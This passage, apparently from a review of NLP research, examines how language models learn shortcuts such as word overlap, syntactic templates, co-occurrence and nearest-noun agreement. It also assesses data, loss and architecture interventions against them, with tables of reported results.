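| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the heuristics are absent after pretraining and emerge as the fine-tuning set grows. Scores near 0.6 are weak evidence of absence, so they repeated the test on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, where the scores were 0.68 for MNLI and 0.70 for HANS. Pretraining could still make word overlap easy to extract, which would help explain why models learn to use it so readily during fine-tuning.

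With the labelled probe, the change appears between 1,000 and 8,000 examples. After that, the gap doesn't grow at this layer (15 points, then 14), and the HANS score falls and then recovers. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux call the fall unexpected and note that it is smaller at layer 24.

The probe's scores on MNLI and HANS both stay around 0.6 or below through the first 19 layers, and a gap opens between them in the last five. The gap is widest at layer 21 in the model with 16,000 examples, where the probe scores 0.84 on MNLI and 0.57 on HANS. The HANS score rises to 0.72 by layer 23, so the later layers hold more of the relevant information than layer 21. The model's answers on HANS nevertheless remain at chance.

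Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux take the 0.72 to mean that the network retains information about the task that the model doesn't use. Wei and colleagues found something similar when BERT chose the more common verb form despite having the information that the agreement rule requires. But HANS comes from a small number of templates, each with a fixed label, so a probe trained on those labels may learn to recognise the templates. CCS, which can't learn the templates this way, stays at 0.51. However, CCS is unreliable, as its five runs on MNLI at 16,000 examples ranged from 0.52 to 0.88.

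Conversely, a probe can detect a shortcut that the model hardly uses. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters to classify sentiment. In 99 per cent of the training examples, a speaker label at the start revealed the answer. Probes could easily read the label from the models' vectors, but one model, Gemma, still classified 84 per cent of unlabelled sentences correctly. When capital letters revealed the answer instead, its accuracy on unaltered sentences dropped to 60 per cent.

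Singh also trained the models on selections from MNLI in which high word overlap went with entailment 99 per cent of the time, and low overlap with the other labels. Llama scored 95.8 per cent when overlap gave the right answer and 81.1 per cent on a balanced set. If overlap gave the wrong answer for half of the balanced set, Llama got about 66 per cent of that half right, so it used overlap but did not rely on it entirely.

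### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to associate a grammatical pattern with a kind of answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

To study this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each relation, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template, defined by a sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, such as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so only the form of the sentence indicated the relation. They then tested each fact in its own relation's template and in one from a different subject area.

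| Version of the template | 1B, own | 1B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| With synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| With antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| With random words of the same class | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrased | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The drop between templates is large, and it is no smaller for the bigger model. The antonym row is the most striking because the models give the trained answer even when the sentence means nearly the opposite.

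The row with random words does not fit the explanation well. Those sentences keep the sequence of parts of speech, so a model relying on it should still answer correctly, but accuracy is at most 0.24. The synonym and antonym versions replace only key words. The models may therefore have learned familiar strings of words rather than an abstract sentence pattern, which would make this shortcut more like an n-gram.

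Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection. On sentiment classification with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar templates and 0.48 on others, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered its original version correctly. A model that fails one wording of a template will often fail a slightly different one, so this procedure would produce a gap even without any link between syntax and subject. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they can't confirm that the model was trained on FlanV2.

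### Facts and co-occurrence

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" could ignore "born" and give the place that appears most often with Obama in its training text. For BERT, that place is Chicago, which is wrong. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) tested this shortcut and two others: repeating a memorised sentence, and giving the answer that appears most often with the wording, whoever the subject is.

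The direct test would be to retrain each model on altered text, which was too expensive. They estimated the effect from existing models, using a standard formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z = z)\, P(Z = z)$$

For the Obama shortcut, *X* is whether a candidate answer is the one that occurs most often with the subject, *Y* is whether the model predicts it, and *Z* is how often the candidate and subject occur together, grouped into five bands. The formula compares candidates within each band and averages over the bands, so that the effect of frequency alone isn't attributed to *X*. The test included prompts with a different relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of", where a model that uses the whole prompt should change its answer.

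In BERT-base, appearing most often with the subject raised a candidate answer's chance of being predicted by 18.5 percentage points. On this measure, a model that always followed the shortcut would score 100, and one that always answered correctly would score 0.2. The effect varied widely by relation. Averaged over 25 BERT models, it was 57.6 points for capitals but only 1.9 for birthplaces, so the Obama example is not typical. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both *X* and *Y*, and Elazar and colleagues left testing that assumption to later work.

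They also trained a RoBERTa model for 83 passes over Wikipedia and a collection of books, and examined 84 checkpoints, one from before training and one after each pass. Both co-occurrence effects levelled off after about 20 passes. The effect of memorised sentences stayed near zero for 30 passes, then rose slowly to 5.4 points. Accuracy on the facts mostly stayed around 22 per cent. This was an early attempt to follow such shortcuts through training, and nothing in the results resembles a rule replacing them. But each pass was about 1,200 steps, so a phase as short as the nearest-noun phase in Pythia would have ended before the first trained checkpoint.

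Following co-occurrence is sometimes the best a model can do. Elazar and colleagues give the example of guessing that Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name is Italian. That guess is reasonable unless the training text included his birthplace.

Raw co-occurrence counts are also poor predictors of a model's output. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) points out that "Paris" and "Europe" often occur together, but models complete "Paris is located in" with "France". Conversely, a model can reliably give the right answer for a rare name if the answer nearly always appears with that name. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) summarises related work in which co-occurrence predicted, but did not fully explain, which facts a model acquires in pretraining.

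Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used invented facts, so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers. They fine-tuned models on sentences such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", in ten phrasings, and measured a negation ratio:

$$\frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

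A model that has learned the fact should have a ratio well above 1. The ratios were close to 1, although the models gave Copperton a much higher probability than other cities. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered every direct question correctly, but only 58 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 39 per cent of questions that combined two facts. The version with 70 billion parameters did no better on either of these two types.

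### How far the parallel with grammar goes

The overlap shortcut is about as reliable on its training data as matching the verb to the nearest noun is for agreement. But Pythia learns to match verbs to the nearest noun before it can reliably find the subject, whereas BERT could already find subjects before fine-tuning taught it the overlap shortcut, which doesn't use them.

Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the shortcut, since the same network did equally well on MNLI and HANS, as measured by the labelled probe, when half its examples came from HANS. A shortage of evidence is more plausible. MNLI has only 261 examples that contradict the lexical overlap shortcut, whereas a single Pythia step contains about 5,000 verbs that don't agree with the nearest noun, on the earlier illustrative figures. Paape's suggestion about efficient encoding concerns what models learn from running text,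 and the fine-tuning results give it little support.

A model that has learned agreement can apply the rule to a new noun, but facts often follow no general rule. Knowing other capitals doesn't help a model recall Andoria's, so how often a fact appears in training remains important. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied checkpoints of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo-2, and found that the link between a fact's frequency and whether the model recalls it appeared early and then grew stronger.

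Questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" are an intermediate case, because the facts are separate but the method of comparing them is general. The order of learning here looks much more like that for agreement. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, the small models first relied on how often each country was mentioned, then chose whichever country came first or last in the question, and finally learned the correct method. The frequency shortcut works fairly well because larger countries tend to get more mentions.

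When the researchers balanced the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the correct method emerged sooner. This is direct evidence that uneven frequencies cause this first phase. The phases came in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared for every task and size. Even late in training, the small models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country, much as BERT remained more accurate on the more common form of a verb.

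## Can changes to data or training prevent the shortcut?

Researchers have tried to stop language models from learning grammatical shortcuts by changing the training text, the loss or the network. Some of these changes make models more accurate on sentences with attractors, but they can also make models less accurate on easy sentences. Some of the reported improvements are too small to distinguish from chance.

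The easy sentences matter because they are far more common. Michaelov and Arnett note that models learn simple agreement early in training, from about as much text as a person encounters, and even in languages with little text available. A useful remedy would improve agreement after "The key to the cabinets" without making it worse after "The key".

### Training only on sentences with attractors

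The most direct remedy is to train on more sentences in which the shortcut fails. Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020), in *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well*, tested an extreme version of this remedy. They took two sets of 97,842 sentences from the Wikipedia corpus of Linzen and colleagues: a natural set, in which 93 per cent of the sentences had no attractor, and a selected set, in which every sentence had at least one. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on each set, with five random seeds, and tested them all on the same 157,000 sentences.

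Some networks learned to predict the next word, and others to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table shows the LSTM's error rates by the number of attractors in the test sentence.

| Task | Training set | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Natural | 2% | 9% | 16% | 22% |
| Next word | Attractors only | 11% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Classification | Natural | 3% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
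| Classification | Attractors only | 40% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

A network that had learned the rule would also get the easy sentences right. On the natural mixture of sentences, the language model trained only on sentences with attractors would make about four times as many errors overall as the model trained on the natural mixture. In simple sentences, it also gave the right verb form a smaller advantage, on average about 13 times the probability of the wrong form, compared with about 300 times after natural training.

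Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks learned a subtler heuristic than simply disagreeing with the nearest noun, but they don't identify it. Simple disagreement would often have failed, because more than 30 per cent of the intervening nouns in the selected set had the same number as the subject. In two of three constructions that the networks had seen in training, the LSTM got worse when the intervening noun matched the subject, so unfamiliar sentence structure doesn't fully explain the results.

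Part of the drop may come from a different default verb form. About 67 per cent of subjects were singular in the natural set and 45 per cent in the selected set, so a preference for singular verbs would have helped only the first group of networks. The language models may have done better than the classifiers on easy sentences because they learned from every verb, including verbs that come right after their subjects inside relative clauses.

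These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern small recurrent networks and an all-or-nothing choice of data. Later work with Transformers is more encouraging about mixed data. Ahuja and colleagues' model learned the rule quickly when about one training example in eleven ruled out the shortcut. Varied sentence structures also help, though both findings come from artificial sentences. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and removes deeply embedded sentences from the text from which a model learns its first language. It counts these sentences, like attractors, as evidence for the agreement rule because they show how clauses nest. If that is right, a text could favour the rule without containing many attractors.

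### Penalising n-gram predictions

Another approach is to leave the real text alone and discourage the model from using short word sequences. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* did this in 2020 with an "anti-model", a deliberately limited model that generates examples of what not to learn. The researchers fitted a trigram model to the training text and used it to produce fake sentences such as "he visits the same time". They then trained an LSTM to give high probability to the real text and low probability to the fake text:

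$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log p(w_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_j \log\big(1 - p(v_j)\big)$$

Here the *w* are words of real text, the *v* are words of fake text, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Each probability depends on the preceding words. The second term grows when the model predicts the fake words well.

The table shows agreement error rates on Wikipedia sentences, with *α* set to 8. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the agreement corpus after its ordinary training.

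| Model and training | No attractors | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no penalty | 0.7% | 2.8% | 7.3% | 12.9% |
| LSTM, with penalty | 1.2% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-2, before fine-tuning | 7.7% | 14.8% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned with penalty | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

The penalty nearly halved the LSTM's errors on sentences with five attractors, but only 161 test sentences had that many. Errors increased on the more than 1.1 million sentences with none. Weighting each error rate by the number of sentences gives about 10,000 errors without the penalty and 15,000 with it. So the penalty weakened the shortcut but made the model worse at agreement overall. The researchers attribute this to trigrams being a good guide to agreement when the subject and verb are close together.

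In the GPT-2 control, fine-tuning on the agreement corpus removed most of the model's errors, and adding the penalty made almost no further difference. The results for NPIs were also inconclusive. On sentences where a relative clause separates the licensor from the NPI, ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-2's accuracy from 83 to 91 per cent. Accuracy was 90 per cent with a weak penalty and 94 per cent with a strong one, but each figure comes from a single run.

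The method also depends on choosing the right anti-model. Fake text from a bigram model helped less than fake text from a trigram model. Text from a 4-gram model was probably too similar to the real sentences, and penalising it increased errors in some conditions.

### Changing the function words

In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) studied which cues in ordinary text help a model learn grammar. Function words such as "the", "of" and "is" are frequent, tend to occur with particular kinds of phrase, and usually mark where a phrase begins or ends. The researchers altered 116 of these words in Wikipedia text in several ways and retrained GPT-2 on each version, with three random seeds. All but one version disrupted at least one of these properties, and the other merged the 116 words into five, which made each even more frequent.

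They changed the BLiMP sentences in the same way as the training text and left out sets where a function word distinguished the grammatical sentence from the ungrammatical one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Version of the text | Agreement | NPIs | GPT-2 average | 5-gram average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural English | 68.5 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.5 |
| No function words | 54.0 | 50.3 | 60.7 | 54.1 |
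| One word for each of five classes | 58.9 | 55.0 | 70.9 | 55.4 |
| Ten invented words for each original | 65.6 | 53.3 | 69.7 | 52.8 |
| Choice depends only on the next word | 56.2 | 54.6 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Random choice | 56.0 | 53.1 | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| Moved next to the word they depend on | 67.1 | 47.2 | 69.7 | 54.5 |

GPT-2 learned agreement best from natural English. Yang and colleagues conclude that all three properties help, and that function words' link to types of phrase matters more than their position.

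A simpler explanation for the agreement results is that the models may learn grammatical number largely from a few very common words, and do worse with other verbs when that evidence disappears. The function words include "is", "are", "has" and "have", as well as "this" and "these". In four versions, the choice between "is" and "are" no longer depends on the subject, because both words are missing, merged, random or determined by the next word. Agreement accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points in these versions, but by only 1 to 3 points in the other two, where "is" and "are" still agree with their subjects.

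This would be a useful role for frequency, which also produces the "always choose 'is'" shortcut. But the experiment doesn't show whether the lower-scoring models followed the nearest noun, guessed or preferred the more frequent verb form. Two of the altered languages were also very hard to learn. When models had to recognise sentences of their own language among seven options, those trained on random function words scored 16 per cent, and those trained on ten invented words for each original scored 6 per cent. Models trained on the other versions all scored above 96 per cent.

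The results for "ever" and similar words are less informative because even the model trained on natural English scored only slightly above chance.

### Training on brackets before English

A model can also be trained on an artificial language before it sees any English. One such language, k-Shuffle Dyck, consists only of brackets. Each opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the sequence, but pairs of different types can cross, as in "( [ ( ] ) )". To predict which closing brackets are possible, a model has to track which types are still open, somewhat as it has to track a subject until the verb appears.

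*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports that training on bracket sequences first helped models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters learn English. As a control, the researchers replaced the bracket sequences with text generated by n-gram models fitted to them. This helped less, and unigram text was worst, so the benefit depended on more than which brackets tend to be neighbours. The researchers interpreted the benefit as a bias towards linguistic structure.

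Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this interpretation on a larger scale. In their main experiments, they trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on four mixtures of ordinary text. They trained each model first on about 1 billion tokens of brackets, then on 21 billion tokens of ordinary text. For comparison, they trained other models without the bracket phase or with more ordinary text in its place.

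They averaged results over six checkpoints from the second half of training. They called a gain stable if its average was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints, which is not a demanding standard.

| Test | Settings with a gain | Settings with a stable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten general tasks, such as reading comprehension | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Predicting a repeated list of nouns | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
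| BLiMP | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Only one setting produced a stable gain on BLiMP. Accuracy there rose by 4.1 points with brackets and by 3.7 points in the comparison model, which had spent the first phase on ordinary text, so the brackets contributed little even there. The same setting had the largest gain on subject-verb agreement, at 8.1 points with brackets and 7.1 with ordinary text.

The general benefit lasted. At 3 billion parameters, a model prepared with brackets did slightly better on the general tasks after 63 billion tokens of one mixture than the unprepared model did after 84 billion. Grammar-like nesting doesn't seem to be responsible, though, because sequences with no nested structure worked nearly as well. These came from a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both kinds of sequence train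 a model to retrieve information from a specific earlier position. A task that only required remembering which symbols had already appeared made later performance much worse.

Agreement also requires information from an earlier position, but usually from only a few words back, where models may need little extra help. The brackets may still help at the very start of training. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their models every 1,000 steps, whereas Michaelov and Arnett saw both shortcuts within the first 512 steps of Pythia's training, which used batches of about the same size. The results therefore don't show whether one could steer the early phase in which Manna and colleagues think wrong preferences form.

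### Building sentence structure into the model

Researchers can also build sentence structure into a model. Bansal and colleagues tested a mild version of this, an LSTM whose design favours nested phrases. Its errors were almost the same as the ordinary LSTM's, and it had the same trouble with easy sentences after training only on sentences with attractors.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *GiLT*, with a Transformer that builds a dependency graph as it reads or generates a sentence. The graph links words such as a verb and its subject. For each earlier word, the model calculates how many links the word has, how far it is from the current word along the links, and how far it is from the root of the graph. These numbers influence how much attention the Transformer gives to that word. To teach the model to build such graphs, they trained it on news text that they had run through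 an automatic parser.

They tested the models on a tenth of BLiMP and on the test suites from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets no credit on the agreement items in those suites.

| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP | Test suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, 252 million parameters | 14.8 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
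| Plain Transformer, 334 million parameters | 14.7 | 75.4 | 71.8 |
| GiLT with syntactic trees | 15.5 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| GiLT with the best semantic graphs | 14.9 | 75.7 | 79.7 |

The larger plain Transformer has slightly more parameters than GiLT. Since it did no better on the test suites than the smaller one, size doesn't explain GiLT's 7.6-point improvement there. The 0.6-point difference on BLiMP is about 40 pairs out of 6,700. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw larger changes between checkpoints of a single run.

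The advantage was also much smaller when Huang and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2 model. Fine-tuning it on the news text alone raised its score on the test suites from 79.4 to 84.6, and adding the graphs raised the score to 85.5. As with the anti-model, most of the improvement came from the extra text.

The attention example is suggestive but easy to overinterpret. In "Writing long reports every week is boring", the plain Transformer gave much of its attention to the most recent noun, while GiLT attended to "Writing" at the word "is". But by then the model had already read the verb. It had to predict the verb at "week", where GiLT spread its attention over "long reports" and "every week".

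Adjusting a network's attention is a smaller intervention than building in a parser. Chen and colleagues briefly suppressed BERT's attention to grammatical links, and Kumon and Yanaka amplified three attention heads in an already trained Pythia model. Both changes had modest effects on BLiMP.

### What a benchmark average can hide

Huang and colleagues' scores on the two benchmarks sometimes moved in opposite directions. When they removed information about each word's depth in the graph, the BLiMP score rose from 75.7 to 76.4, while the score on the test suites fell from 79.7 to 73.8. Someone who looked only at BLiMP would have concluded that the model had improved.

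One reason is that a benchmark average includes many constructions unrelated to the shortcut. BLiMP has 67 sets, so raising accuracy on one of them from 0 to 100 per cent would raise the average by only 1.5 points. A change to data or training could therefore remove a shortcut with hardly any effect on the average. It could also raise the average by improving accuracy on pronouns or irregular verbs while the model still matched verbs to the nearest noun.

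Gains on some types of sentence can also offset losses on others in the average. On constructed sentences, Bansal and colleagues' LSTM averaged 78 per cent with either training set. After training only on sentences with attractors, it was 7 points better when a prepositional phrase followed an inanimate subject but 13 points worse on the simplest sentences. When Yang and colleagues merged the function words into five, accuracy on agreement fell by 9.6 points, but the average fell by only 1.8. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose by 6.6 points, partly because there were fewer possible fillers to distinguish.

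The measured effect of brackets also varies with the checkpoint and the random seed. In half of Yamaguchi and colleagues' 12 settings, the effect on BLiMP at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign from the average over six checkpoints. For one 500-million-parameter model, an apparent gain of 2.9 points became a loss of 0.3. Three random seeds for one of the 3-billion-parameter models gave effects of −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9.

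None of these three 2026 studies reports accuracy separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns, so none can show that a change removed the nearest-noun shortcut. If accuracy rose where the two nouns differ in number and stayed the same where they match, that would be good evidence that the shortcut had weakened.

### Larger models and more text

The models that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained only on ordinary text show the effect of model size without special intervention. The figures below are averages over the four text mixtures, with each model trained on 21 billion tokens. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

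| Parameters | HellaSwag | BLiMP | Agreement | NPIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 36.0% | 79.2% | 86.1% | 59.8% |
| 1 billion | 39.6% | 78.7% | 84.6% | 60.2% |
| 3 billion | 43.9% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 61.3% |

The larger models were clearly better at HellaSwag but no better at agreement, and only slightly better at NPIs. Training on more text had a similar effect. Between 21 and 100 billion tokens of training on one mixture, the 3-billion-parameter model's average on the general tasks rose from 56.0 to 64.7 per cent, while its BLiMP score rose only from 82.3 to 83.0.

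More specific tests do show some effects of size. Paape found that the illusion with "ever" faded in larger Pythia models, and Güven and colleagues found that larger models' performance on an NPI pair depended less on whether a 5-gram model could solve it. But agreement attraction did not depend on size in the eleven models von der Malsburg and Padó tested.

*Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* is more pessimistic, arguing that larger models, more text and longer training all make the problem worse. Each generally improved predictions of the fake trigram text, which the researchers took as a sign of growing reliance on n-grams. But trigram text is made of three-word stretches of real English, so a model that predicts English better should also predict much of this text better. Later work on Pythia by Belrose and colleagues suggests that large models may also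 predict it better because they can identify the kind of text from the start of a passage.

For a rare construction, adding a few relevant sentences to the training data can help more than using a much larger model, as Renduchintala and Bhatia found with reflexives. The nearest-noun shortcut is a different problem, because every large batch of ordinary text already contains thousands of counterexamples.
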